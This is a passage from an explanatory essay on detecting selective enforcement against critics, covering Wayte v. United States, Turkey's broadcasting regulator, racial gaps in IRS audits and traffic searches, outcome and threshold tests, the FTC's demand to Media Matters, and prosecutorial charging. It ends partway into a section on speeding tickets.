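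The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government, seven to two, in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). Justice Powell wrote that Wayte had to prove both that the policy had a discriminatory effect and that officials had a discriminatory purpose, and that he had proved neither. On effect, Powell reasoned that the government had treated all reported non-registrants alike and had prosecuted some who never protested in public. It had not investigated people whose letters merely criticised registration, and any protester could avoid prosecution by registering and still go on protesting. On purpose, Wayte had to show that officials chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on protesters, not just that they knew it would have that effect.

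Powell also rejected the claim that the policy violated free speech regardless of its purpose. He reasoned that relying on reports saved a costly search, that the letters were strong evidence that the men had refused deliberately, and that ignoring open defiance would have encouraged others to refuse. The agency meant to use the policy only until it had a better one.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented. He thought the Court had answered the wrong question, because Wayte had shown enough to see the government's documents and no court could fairly reject his claim until he had seen them. Marshall also thought the majority had misunderstood the claim. Wayte was challenging how the Justice Department had decided whom to count as a possible defendant, not accusing it of favouring some known offenders over others.

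### The missing denominator

Much of the disagreement between Powell and Marshall comes down to the pool each compared the defendants with.

| Pool | Men in it | Share indicted by March 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| All estimated non-registrants | 674,000 | About 1 in 42,000 |
| Non-registrants reported to the agency | More than 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 60 |
| Men referred to the Justice Department | 286 | About 1 in 18 |

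None of these figures measures a disparity, because nobody had counted the vocal men in any of the three pools. Marshall conceded that the record had no such breakdown even for the men who reached the Justice Department. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of the 674,000 were vocal and 400 of them were among 1,000 men reported, the chance of being on the agency's list would have been 20% for a vocal non-registrant and 0.09% for a quiet one, a ratio of more than 200. If officials then treated everyone on the list identically, there would be a very large gap in Marshall's pool and none in Powell's.

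At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice suggested to Wayte's lawyer, Mark Rosenbaum, that any system of prosecution must single people out. Rosenbaum agreed, and said the issue was whether the government could rely on a policy triggered only by political speech or petition. The third-party reports weaken his description, since a neighbour could report a man who had never protested. But they don't fully refute it, because neighbours are more likely to know about a man who makes speeches.

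Whether the wider pool is the right one depends partly on whether the authority could have reached the people in it. The trial court inferred that the government could have found quiet non-registrants and had chosen not to. The U.S. Department of Justice described a long effort to find them. A court ruling on privacy had blocked the use of Social Security numbers until Congress changed the law. The addresses in Social Security files proved out of date, and the tax agency concluded that the law barred it from sharing its own. Selective Service did not begin matching Social Security records with state driver's licence lists until early 1983. It seems more likely that the agency used the only list it had than that it avoided a better one, although the government never produced all the documents that might have settled the matter.

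The new system also provided a rough benchmark. By June 1984 it had produced more than 160,000 names, and the government had drawn 599 of them at random for investigation. Every man in the draw who had a duty to register did so when pressed, and none was prosecuted. If quiet offenders nearly always registered when pressed, even random selection would have led mainly to prosecutions of open resisters, so the mix of defendants alone can't prove bias. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from a party to the case, and because earlier prosecutions had made the threat credible to the men in the random draw. It also doesn't cover the warning letters and FBI visits, which vocal men were probably far more likely to receive in the first two years.

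Wayte's letters are also difficult evidence because they contained both his protest and his admission that he refused to register, which was all the law could punish. The fairest comparison would be with men who had never protested but who refused just as firmly after a neighbour reported them. Powell wrote in his opinion that the government prosecuted men who had not protested publicly, but he didn't say how many. He also noted that some of the supposedly vocal defendants had said nothing before their indictment except in a letter to the government. They would not count as critics if the definition requires public opposition.

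The authority holds the missing numbers, so a defendant can rarely supply them. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a case about race, the government opposed disclosure partly by arguing that there was no evidence it had failed to prosecute nonblack defendants, according to FindLaw's summary. The Supreme Court sided with the government, so defendants now need some evidence of unequal treatment before they can demand the files where such evidence is most likely to be found.

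### Turkey's broadcasting regulator

Counts of sanctions against critical media usually lack a denominator too. Turkey's broadcasting regulator, the Radio and Television Supreme Council (RTÜK), reportedly imposed 54 sanctions on news and commentary programmes in 2025. Of these, 45 were against three channels known for criticising the government: Sözcü TV (16), Tele 1 (15) and Halk TV (14). The figures come from council member Tuncay Keser, who called 2025 a difficult year for critical journalism, and appear in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s broadcasting regulator imposes 99 sanctions, fines outlets $5.3 million in 2025*.

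İlhan Taşçı, whom the main opposition party nominated to the council, gave a different count of 52 sanctions on opposition stations and none on pro-government ones, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s broadcasting regulator targets opposition TV stations in 2025, spares pro-government outlets*. Keser's list also includes smaller penalties on channels such as Star TV and Kanal D, so the two men may have counted different programmes or classified channels differently. Both are critics of the council's decisions, so their figures need checking against the decisions themselves.

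RTÜK describes a neutral process for selecting cases, which Demir summarises from the regulator's website in *RTÜK’s 10-year record*, an analysis for the monitoring site Expression Interrupted. Cases arise from monitoring by RTÜK's experts, viewers' complaints and broadcasters' checks on themselves. The experts write reports on suspected breaches, and the council votes on them. Turkish law describes the council as impartial and autonomous, though parliament elects its nine members in proportion to party strength, which gives the governing party and its allies a majority. The official grounds for the 2025 sanctions included defamation, offending national and moral values, and exceeding the limits of criticism. By this account, all 45 sanctions against the three channels were responses to rule violations.

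Differences in airtime are unlikely to explain the concentration. If the three channels broadcast a fifth of Turkey's news and commentary, they received 20 times as many sanctions per hour as other channels. If they broadcast half, they received five times as many. The rates would be equal only if the three channels broadcast five-sixths of the total, which is hard to believe because A Haber, TVNET, Ülke TV and several other pro-government channels also carry news.

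Differences in conduct are harder to rule out as an explanation. Hours of live political argument may well produce more insults than a bulletin of ministers' speeches. A rule against exceeding the limits of criticism also affects mainly critics, even when officials apply it evenly, and the fault then lies in the rule. To show selective enforcement, a researcher would have to find broadcasts on pro-government channels that broke the same rule as badly and went unpunished.

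There are some signs of such broadcasts. The International Press Institute (IPI) reported figures from Taşçı showing that the pro-government channel ATV drew the most complaints in 2020, and that RTÜK reviewed just two of 102,500 public complaints. Taşçı also told Demir that a presenter on a pro-government channel had said, in effect, that doctors deserved the violence they faced. Nearly 100,000 complaints followed within a day, and RTÜK did nothing. But the number of complaints also depends on the size of a channel's audience and how well the channel's opponents organise, so the totals alone don't establish that ATV broke more rules.

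They do help to show where cases are selected. If RTÜK reviews almost no complaints, most cases must start with its own experts. Taşçı says that during his time on the council it had never rejected an expert's report. If he is right, the council's vote doesn't screen out any cases, and any bias in selection enters when somebody decides which programmes to watch and which breaches to write up. The most useful evidence would be the monitoring logs, including suspected breaches that the experts noted and dropped. Lawyers could then read transcripts from both kinds of channel, without knowing which channel each came from, and judge whether RTÜK had applied the same standard to both.

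The choice of category also affects whether bias is visible here. RTÜK's activity reports list 15,678 fines between 2013 and 2022, worth about 443 million lira. Most concerned matters such as television serials, misleading advertising and public morality. In 2022 the regulator issued 2,159 fines, while five opposition channels received about 54 penalties, so an analyst who looked only at the total would barely notice them. Among news broadcasters, the pro-government channels listed by Taşçı received four penalties that year, by his figures. That is few enough to be suspicious, but it contradicts the claim in the headline of Demir's article that RTÜK fined only opposition media.

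### Random audits as a benchmark

A benchmark for selection can count everyone the authority could have picked, or only those who were breaking the rules. A register supplies the first, and random audits can supply the second. The authority draws a random sample and examines it closely whether or not anything looks suspicious, which reveals violations among people it would otherwise have ignored. A researcher can then compare ordinary selections with what the random sample shows about each group's conduct. (Comparing hit rates, the share of searches or investigations that find a violation, requires no random sample but has problems of its own.)

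*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare Black and non-Black taxpayers in the United States. The study had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000 in the ordinary way. It also had 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and checked almost line by line.

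The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. A study of critics may need a similar step, because linking people who wrote hostile articles to a register of licence holders often gives only a probable match. Two simple ways of using such probabilities tend to err in opposite directions.

Suppose the IRS audits 2% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others. Half of all taxpayers have an 80% chance of being Black and the other half a 20% chance, which makes the audit rates in the two halves 1.8% and 1.2%. One method weights each taxpayer by the probability of being Black, then by the probability of not being Black. It gives averages of 1.68% and 1.32%, a gap of only 0.36 points instead of 1, because each average includes people from the other group. The other method measures how fast the audit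 rate rises with the probability:

$$\frac{1.8-1.2}{0.8-0.2} = 1 \text{ percentage point}$$

This answer is correct here, but it would be too high if the names and neighbourhoods that suggest a taxpayer is Black were also associated with something else that attracts audits, such as poverty. When one estimate is too low and the other too high, the true gap lies between them. Elzayn and colleagues found this pattern in about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, where people had stated their race.

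The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The true gap lay between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the IRS audited only about half a percent of all returns. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Among single men with dependents who claimed the credit, the IRS audited 7.73% of Black claimants and 3.46% of the others, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

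Deliberate racial bias is an unlikely explanation, because a programme that had no data on race automatically selected about three-quarters of the audited returns claiming the credit, without human review. The amount of unpaid tax did not explain the gap either. When Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported, Black claimants faced more audits in every group.

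The main cause was that the IRS had designed the programme to find people who overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. The actual selection formula is confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues built their own and tested them on the random audits. A formula designed to find overclaimed credits picked Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax picked them less often. The claimants who underpaid most had typically hidden business income, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Returns from Black taxpayers appeared more likely to break the rules on which children a person may claim. Switching to total unpaid tax would have uncovered more of it, but at a higher cost per audit, because disputes over dependents are cheaper to audit.

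Whether the gap was unwarranted therefore depends partly on which violations should count. Conduct explains some of the gap if the aim is to stop overclaimed credits, although Elzayn and colleagues found the gap larger than differences in overclaiming would imply, and conduct doesn't justify the gap if the aim is to collect unpaid tax. A regulator could burden critics in the same way by prioritizing a violation that critics commit more often, such as late paperwork on foreign grants, over worse violations that its friends commit. The formula wouldn't mention criticism, so anyone auditing it for bias would have to ask who chose the priority and why.

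The size of the racial gap is not evidence about critics, and few authorities could copy the study exactly. If 1% of taxpayers were critics, a random sample of 72,000 would include about 720 of them. At the same rate, a safety regulator that made 500 random inspections would reach about five. OSHA's random lists of construction projects are a start, but inspections from those lists come last in its order of priority. A small regulator could instead select extra critics at random and weight the results, provided that somebody outside the agency identified the critics and made the draw.

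### When political alignment changes

Where random audits don't exist, a researcher can look for an event, such as an election, that changes who the authority's allies are without changing how anyone behaves. US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, are appointed by the president and can prosecute state and local officials for corruption. In *Is justice blind?*, Davis and White (2019) asked whether these prosecutors obtained fewer corruption convictions in states whose governor belonged to the president's party. They compared party allies with party opponents and did not study people who had criticised the prosecutors.

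Davis and White's data covered all 50 states from 1976 to 2015. In Colorado, federal prosecutors won 0.65 corruption convictions per million inhabitants in years when the governor and president shared a party, and 2.60 when they did not, allowing a two-year lag for appointments and trials. The gap in one state could be a coincidence, so Davis and White used statistical models that control for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. Illinois, for example, would not count as a victim of bias merely because it had more corruption than Vermont. On average, convictions fell by roughly 9% when the governor and president shared a party.

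They then ran a placebo test, which applies the same analysis to an outcome that the suspected bias should not affect. Alignment made no detectable difference to the total number of federal criminal convictions in a state. This counts against the idea that presidents send fewer prosecutors and less money to friendly states, since a general shortage should have reduced convictions of every kind. Presidents could still have moved only corruption investigators away from those states. Real corruption might also change when a party gains power in both places, but only a fall would explain the result, and it isn't obvious why allies in office should become more honest.

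A statewide count of convictions is especially useful for studying selection because it falls when prosecutors drop cases to protect allies. Research that starts from filed charges misses those cases. But Davis and White did not classify defendants by party, so the count can't show who benefited. Prosecutors may have spared allies in friendly states, pursued opponents in hostile ones, or done both. The effect was clear under Republican presidents, but most of the estimates for Democratic presidents were too imprecise to support a conclusion. A conviction also comes at the end of a long process, so some of the 9% may have arisen after selection, in decisions about plea bargains or how hard to press a case.

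Close elections offer a sharper comparison, because chance plays a large part in who wins them. Supporters of a candidate who barely lost should resemble supporters of one who barely won, except that the second group's candidate is now in office. Downey (2016) applied this idea to indictments of US labour union leaders after the candidate they had backed narrowly lost. Backing a losing candidate is closer to public criticism than a governor's party membership is, but many union leaders who back one candidate never criticise the other, and criticism of the prosecutors is rarer still.

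The same reasoning could apply to critics whenever a new government takes office. A newspaper that attacked the old ministers may support the new ones, while its rival starts criticizing them. If inspectors then stop visiting the first newspaper and start visiting the second, and neither has changed how it keeps its accounts or treats its staff, the newspapers' conduct cannot explain the switch.

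## Investigative intensity: how hard the authority looks

After an authority opens a case, officials decide how thoroughly to investigate it. An inspector can check a roofing contractor's ladders and leave within the hour, or spend two weeks interviewing every employee and reading five years of injury records. An authority could therefore select critics at the same rate as everyone else and still treat them worse by investigating them more thoroughly.

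### Measuring effort

The first five measures below describe what officials put into an investigation, and the last two describe what came out of it.

| Measure | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Hours by everyone who worked on the case | Large sites take longer |
| Documents demanded | Categories, years covered, pages | One broad category can cover more than ten narrow ones |
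| Searches and interviews | How many, and how many without notice | Uncooperative firms may need more of both |
| Scope | Premises and rules checked | Inspectors widen the scope when they find something |
| Length | Days of active inquiry | An open case may sit idle |
| Violations found | Number and severity | More effort finds more |
| Cases closed without a finding | Share of investigations | The firm may be innocent, or the search superficial |

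How hard an inspector looks depends partly on what they find. If one saw has no guard, a good inspector checks the other saws, and the extra hours result from the firm's conduct. The fairest comparison therefore uses choices officials made before they found anything, such as which documents they requested in the first letter. Researchers can separately test whether officials widened the inquiry more often for critics than for others after the same initial discovery. Irrelevant questions, like those the US tax agency asked some applicants for tax exemption, also count as investigative effort.

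### How effort creates a record

Imagine two firms with four violations each. An ordinary inspection finds each violation with probability 0.25, and an intensive one finds each with probability 0.75. If the critic gets the intensive inspection, the expected records are:

$$\text{comparison firm: } 4 \times 0.25 = 1 \qquad \text{critic: } 4 \times 0.75 = 3$$

The critic's record is three times as bad for identical conduct. The ordinary inspection also has a 32% chance of missing all four violations and leaving the firm with a clean record, compared with 0.4% for the intensive inspection the critic receives.

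This count then affects later decisions. If the agency fines every firm 1,000 per violation, the critic pays 3,000 and the other firm 1,000. A researcher who controls for recorded violations will find no gap in fines, just as controlling for recorded gravity hid the bias when inspectors overstated the gravity of critics' violations.

The bias also carries over into risk scores. A model trained on these records would predict three times as many violations for critics, even if the agency inspected both groups equally often. If the agency then reserves intensive inspections for high-risk firms, the next round of inspections will appear to confirm the scores.

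Dividing violations by inspection hours doesn't correct for how intensively inspectors look. If they find one violation in an ordinary 4-hour inspection of the comparison firm and three in an intensive 24-hour inspection of the critic, the rates are one every 4 hours and one every 8. The critic looks more careful only because inspectors find the easy violations first.

A better remedy is to send a second inspector, who doesn't know what the first one found, to a sample of firms in each group. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing animals and then seeing how many of the next catch have marks. With 100 firms and 400 violations, two ordinary inspections would find about 100 each, of which 25 would be the same. Two intensive inspections would find about 300 each, with 225 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives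 the true total in both cases:

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{25} = 400 \qquad \frac{300 \times 300}{225} = 400$$

The method assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all violations are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both inspectors will find them, and the estimate will be too low, especially after ordinary inspections.

### The outcome test

Second inspections are expensive, so researchers usually work with the results of an authority's existing investigations. The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which infers the standard that officials applied to each group from how often their decisions succeeded. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with bank loans. If the bank doesn't discriminate, minority borrowers should repay as often as white borrowers,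 even if minority applicants are poorer credit risks on average. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank probably lent only to exceptionally good minority applicants.

For searches and investigations, a lower rate for critics, rather than a higher one, can suggest bias. If investigations of critics find violations less often than investigations of others, officials may have needed less suspicion to investigate a critic. The test doesn't require a count of everyone who could have been investigated, so it is attractive when records begin with an inspection.

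The best-known application concerns race. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999; journal version 2001) examined 1,582 car searches by Maryland police on I-95 between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of those searched, although an earlier study had put them at 18% of motorists on the road.

A hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while an officer's standard concerns the least suspicious driver the officer would still search. Knowles and colleagues connected the two by assuming that drivers respond to the police. In their model, officers want to find drugs, but each search costs them something. If one type of driver carries drugs often enough to be worth more than the cost, officers search that type every time, and those drivers start leaving their drugs at home. If another type rarely carries drugs, officers stop searching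 it, and its drivers become bolder. The process settles when every type of driver is equally likely to be carrying drugs:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{race, everything else the officer sees}) = t_{\text{race}}$$

Here $t$ is the officer's perceived cost of a search. A prejudiced officer behaves as if searching Black drivers cost less, so both $t$ and the hit rate are lower for them. The researcher doesn't need to know what else the officer saw, because the probability is the same for every type of driver within a race.

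Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily produce. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the figures were consistent with officers trying to maximise arrests, without prejudice against Black drivers. For Hispanic drivers the hit rate was 11%, which suggests prejudice under the model, though police had searched only 97 of them. All the data date from after a lawsuit over racial profiling, when the police knew that others would examine their records.

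An authority can have equal hit rates across groups and still treat them unequally. In the model, officers without prejudice may search Black drivers more often because race helps them predict who carries drugs, so innocent Black drivers face more searches than innocent white ones. Knowles and colleagues call this efficient for catching drugs but unfair. Similarly, a regulator that investigated critics more because critics as a group broke more rules could have equal hit rates. Compliant critics would still face more investigations than compliant employers in the comparison group, which is an unwarranted disparity whatever the regulator's motive.

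The model also assumes that drivers know their own chance of being searched and adjust to it. Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, showed that the test can remain valid when officers differ in prejudice and search costs. But Dharmapala, in a later article also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, changed the model to include two levels of offence and the possibility that police never see a potential offender. The same Maryland data were then consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice. Employers probably fit the original model even less well than drivers do, because a driver can stop carrying drugs at once, but a factory owner who expects more inspections after criticising the authority can't fix bad wiring overnight.

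### When one standard gives different hit rates

If people do not adjust their behaviour in this way, average hit rates can differ between groups even when the authority applies the same standard to both. Suppose an authority investigates anyone at least 10% likely to be breaking a rule, whether or not they are a critic. In the comparison group, some people have a 5% risk and others 50%. Among critics, some have a 5% risk and others 20%. The authority does not investigate the 5% cases in either group, so its hit rate is 50% for the comparison group and 20% for critics. The outcome test would wrongly indicate a strong bias against critics.

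Hit rates can just as easily hide bias against critics. Suppose the two groups' risks are swapped, so that half of the critics have a 5% risk and half have 50%, and the authority now investigates every critic while still applying the 10% standard to everyone else. The hit rate is 27.5% for critics and 20% for the others. The authority looks lenient toward critics because investigations of them succeed more often, yet it investigates critics with a 5% risk when it would not investigate anyone else at that level.

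Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because the hit rate depends on people well above the cut-off as well as those at the margin. Comparing search rates as well does not always solve it. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same search rates (71% of one group and 64% of another) and the same hit rates (39% and 44%), but with discrimination in opposite directions. Officers apply a lower standard to the first group in one situation (30% against 35%) and to the second group in the other (25% against 30%).

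Regulators face a further problem, because a hit also depends on how hard they looked. Suppose an agency investigates critics who are 20% likely to have committed a particular violation, but others only if they are 60% likely to have done so. It finds three-quarters of the violations among critics, where it looks intensively, and a quarter among the others:

$$0.20 \times 0.75 = 15\% \qquad 0.60 \times 0.25 = 15\%$$

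The hit rates are identical even though the agency needed only a third as much suspicion to investigate a critic. Researchers should therefore compare investigative effort before they compare hit rates. If effort differs, they can limit the test to violations that even a brief inspection would reveal, such as an expired licence.

### Estimating the standard

The threshold test, which Simoiu and colleagues developed, tries to estimate the standard directly. In their model, an officer who stops a driver judges the probability $p$ that the driver is carrying contraband, and searches if $p$ reaches a threshold $t$. This gives two equations for each group of drivers in each police department:

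$$\text{search rate} = P(p \ge t) \qquad \text{hit rate} = E[\,p \mid p \ge t\,]$$

However, two observed numbers can't determine three unknowns: the threshold, the average level of suspicion and how widely suspicion varies. The test therefore assumes that suspicion follows a beta distribution, and that its average and spread each combine one component for the driver's race with another for the department. Data from many departments then help to determine the thresholds in each. The model also pulls extreme estimates from small departments toward the general pattern.

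Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave the opposite result, with estimated thresholds of 6% suspicion for searching Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the second result is more likely to be right, partly because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search in which the officer reported seeing suspected contraband. Such searches usually succeed,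 so they would raise the hit rate for Black drivers even if officers didn't require more suspicion to search them. The researchers acknowledge that it's difficult to be certain.

The general pattern held across years, times of day, ages and genders. The test also correctly found little difference when day of the week was used in place of race. But the records didn't show what officers suspected. If officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine more often, the test could indicate a double standard where there is none. A regulator likewise has good reason to investigate a 2% chance of an explosion and ignore a 2% chance of a missing form, so a study of critics would have to analyse each type of suspected violation separately.

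With only two groups, the threshold test also has more unknowns than the data can determine. For $D$ offices and $R$ groups, the model has $2(D+R-1)+DR$ unknowns and the data provide $2DR$ numbers. Comparing critics with one other group therefore gives $4D+2$ unknowns and $4D$ numbers. Adding offices does not remove this shortfall of two, so the estimates depend partly on the researcher's prior assumptions. Five offices would be enough if the comparison group were split into supporters of the authority and people who have taken no side. The estimates might still be rough, though, because few critics will have a case in any one office.

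Another approach uses differences between officials to isolate the marginal cases. For example, an agency might assign files to two inspectors at random. Of every 100 critics' files, the cautious inspector investigates 10 and finds violations in 5, while the strict inspector investigates 20 and finds violations in 6. The strict inspector's 10 extra investigations produced one more finding, a marginal hit rate of 10%. In the comparison group, the cautious inspector has the same figures, but the strict one finds violations in 8 of 20, a marginal hit rate of 30%. The strict inspector's extra investigations therefore reached critics who were much less likely to have violations than the others investigated. This calculation doesn't assume a particular curve shape, but it does assume that the strict inspector would investigate everyone the cautious one would, and that both are equally good at finding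 violations.

Anwar and Fang, in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, also compared officers with each other, using data on Florida troopers. They found that troopers of different races searched differently, but found no significant evidence that they differed in racial prejudice. As Simoiu and colleagues point out, the comparison can't detect a bias that all the troopers share.

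### Investigation without a penalty

All of these tests treat an investigation as a way of finding violations, but it also burdens the person being investigated. One simple measure of that burden is the chance of an investigation multiplied by its average length. If an agency investigates 20% of the critics it oversees for 40 hours each and 10% of the others for 10 hours each, the average burden is 8 hours per critic and 1 hour per other person. The burden on critics is eight times as large even if the agency never fines anybody.

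Counting the hours spent on an investigation leaves out much of its burden, as a dispute between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, illustrates. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that corporate advertisements on the social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts, and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded documents. Federal courts blocked both states' demands as likely retaliation for speech.

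In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand of its own. The demand covered 20 categories of information, according to the D.C. Circuit's order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), an appeals court case. These included Media Matters' budgets, its methods for evaluating news sources, the data and code behind its advertising research, and everything it had produced or received in litigation with X over advertiser boycotts since 2023. The law required the FTC to state what violation it was investigating, but the demand did not.

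The FTC said it was investigating whether advertisers and other groups had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain media outlets. It had sent similar demands to 16 other organisations. Media Matters sued in June 2025, claiming the demand was retaliation for its article. In August a district judge blocked the demand, and in October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the judge's order during the appeal.

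The majority relied on circumstantial evidence, including the breadth of the demand, the missing explanation and the earlier demands by the states. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson had also spoken of standing up to the "radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts, and he later hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. Judge Walker, dissenting, replied that the article was a year and a half old and never mentioned the FTC, and that no decision-maker there had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation. He thought Ferguson was enforcing antitrust law, as he had openly promised to do. The majority stressed that its ruling was preliminary and that Media Matters still had to prove a retaliatory motive.

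The Media Matters article criticised X and Musk, so it makes Media Matters a critic of the authority only if the researcher's definition includes criticism of an administration's allies.

The 16 other demands are the most useful comparison in this case. They suggest that Media Matters might have received some demand even if it had never published the article, but retaliation could still have determined how much the FTC asked for. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FTC had not shown whether the other demands were as broad, or explained any difference. A researcher would want to compare the number of categories, the years covered and the requests for editorial material in all 17 demands. Some of the other recipients could be critics too, so demands from unrelated FTC investigations of boycotts would make a better comparison group.

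The FTC never asked a court to enforce the demand, so Media Matters faced no penalty for leaving it unanswered. Its staff still said that former partners had stopped communicating with it, that it had trouble keeping employees, and that it had decided not to report on conditions the FTC had placed on an advertising merger. The FTC called these harms self-inflicted but did not otherwise dispute them at that stage. Normally, the recipient of an FTC demand cannot challenge it until the agency seeks enforcement. The majority allowed an earlier challenge because the harm to speech had already begun. If recipients always had to wait, an agency could send a sweeping demand, never seek to enforce it, and keep the matter away from a judge indefinitely.

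In April 2026, a week after appeal judges had questioned its lawyer sharply, the FTC withdrew the demand. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the agency had also dropped demands to two other groups that track misinformation, after settling related claims against major advertisers. The agency may no longer have needed the documents, or it may have expected to lose. On 4 May, Media Matters (2026) announced a binding settlement in which, by its account, the FTC promised never to send it a substantially similar demand and confirmed that Media Matters was not the target of any investigation. Because of the settlement, no court gave a final ruling on the FTC's motive.

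## Penalty size: harsher sanctions, and what sanctions reveal about selection

The FTC never fined Media Matters. When an authority does impose a penalty, officials make several choices before they set the amount, and in the file those choices often look like facts about the offender. Penalties are therefore harder to compare than they seem, even though the amounts are public.

### How officials arrive at a penalty

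Officials start by deciding which violation to charge. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, give the example of a burglar who travels to the scene in a car with a gun in it. A lenient US prosecutor might ignore the gun and charge only burglary. For the same conduct, a stricter one might also allege that the defendant carried a firearm during a crime of violence, which adds at least five years to the burglary sentence.

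Officials also decide how many violations to charge. An inspector who finds ten unguarded machines might write up one violation or ten. They then choose a penalty within the range the law allows, which can be very wide. The US penalty for computer fraud runs from no prison time to 30 years.

Most cases end in a settlement. About 97% of US federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defendants often bargain over which facts to agree on and what sentence the prosecutor will recommend. A regulator can bargain over the size of a penalty discount or whether the firm must admit fault.

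The effects of these choices multiply:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{base amount} \times \text{counts} \times \text{position in range} \times (1 - \text{settlement discount})$$

Suppose an agency is 20% harsher on critics in each of the four terms. At settlement, for example, critics pay 60% of the proposed fine and everyone else pays 50%. Critics then pay $1.2^4$, or about 2.1 times as much as others for the same conduct. A researcher who compares critics only with employers facing the same charge and number of counts will find that they pay 1.44 times as much. If the researcher also uses initial penalties instead of final ones, the figure falls to 1.2, because initial penalties don't include settlement discounts.

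Final charges can be misleading too. If a prosecutor files a severe charge and drops it in return for a guilty plea, the threat may have made the defendant accept worse terms, but the conviction record would show only the lesser offence. In about 85% of the cases that Rehavi and Starr studied, however, the lead charge was the same at the beginning and the end.

### Charging and the racial gap in federal sentences

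Earlier studies of racial disparity in US federal sentences usually compared people whose convictions carried the same recommended sentence. That recommendation depends on the charge and the agreed facts, so those studies measured only what judges did after prosecutors had made their choices. Rehavi and Starr wanted to include those choices, so they linked records from four agencies to follow 36,659 Black and white male US citizens arrested in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. The main analysis left out drug cases because the charging records didn't give the quantity of drugs.

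Black arrestees received average prison sentences of 65 months and white arrestees 38 months, counting a sentence without prison as zero. Most of this gap came from differences that existed before prosecutors filed charges. Among men with the same arrest offence and criminal history, the median gap was about 13%. It fell to about 9% when Rehavi and Starr also controlled for age, education and federal court district, mainly because Black arrestees were concentrated in districts that gave everyone longer sentences.

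The remaining 9% came largely from charges that carry a mandatory minimum, a prison term that the judge can't go below. The average white arrestee had a 7.5% chance of facing such a charge. The odds for a comparable Black arrestee were 1.75 times as high, which gives a chance of 12.4%:

$$\frac{0.075}{0.925} \times 1.75 = 0.142 \qquad \frac{0.142}{1 + 0.142} = 12.4\%$$

When Rehavi and Starr controlled for whether the initial charges carried a mandatory minimum, the median gap fell from about 9% to about 4%. They had assumed that ambiguous charges carried no minimum, so this drop probably understates the prosecutors' part. Controlling for a more reliable record of the minimums that applied at sentencing reduced the gap to about 3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Charging can therefore account for more than half of the gap that remains after controlling for the arrest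 and the defendant's background, but for a much smaller share of the raw gap.

A researcher who controlled for the charge would see only that small remainder, because the charge on file may already contain the bias.

The arrest offence is a better starting point because prosecutors usually don't write it, but officers can slant it. Rehavi and Starr think any bias among officers probably makes their estimate too low. If officers exaggerated Black suspects' offences, prosecutors would receive weaker cases than the arrest codes indicated, and fair charging would look lenient towards Black suspects. If officers understated those offences, fair charging would look harsh and the estimate would be too high. We also can't tell from the data whether prosecutors consciously considered race or responded to something else that the records omit.

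The same design could be used to study how prosecutors treat critics, although the racial gap doesn't predict that treatment. The design requires a description of the conduct written before the charging decision, such as the original complaint or an inspector's first notes. If the official who sets the charge also edits those notes, the researcher would need photographs or an independent inspection.

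### Discounts on speeding tickets

Officials can also alter the facts on which a penalty depends. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, studied speeding tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol. In most Florida counties, the fine is 135 dollars for driving 9 miles per hour over the limit and higher from 10 over, according to UCLA's *Racial Bias in Policing*. Officers commonly record a speed just below this threshold, which lowers the driver's fine.

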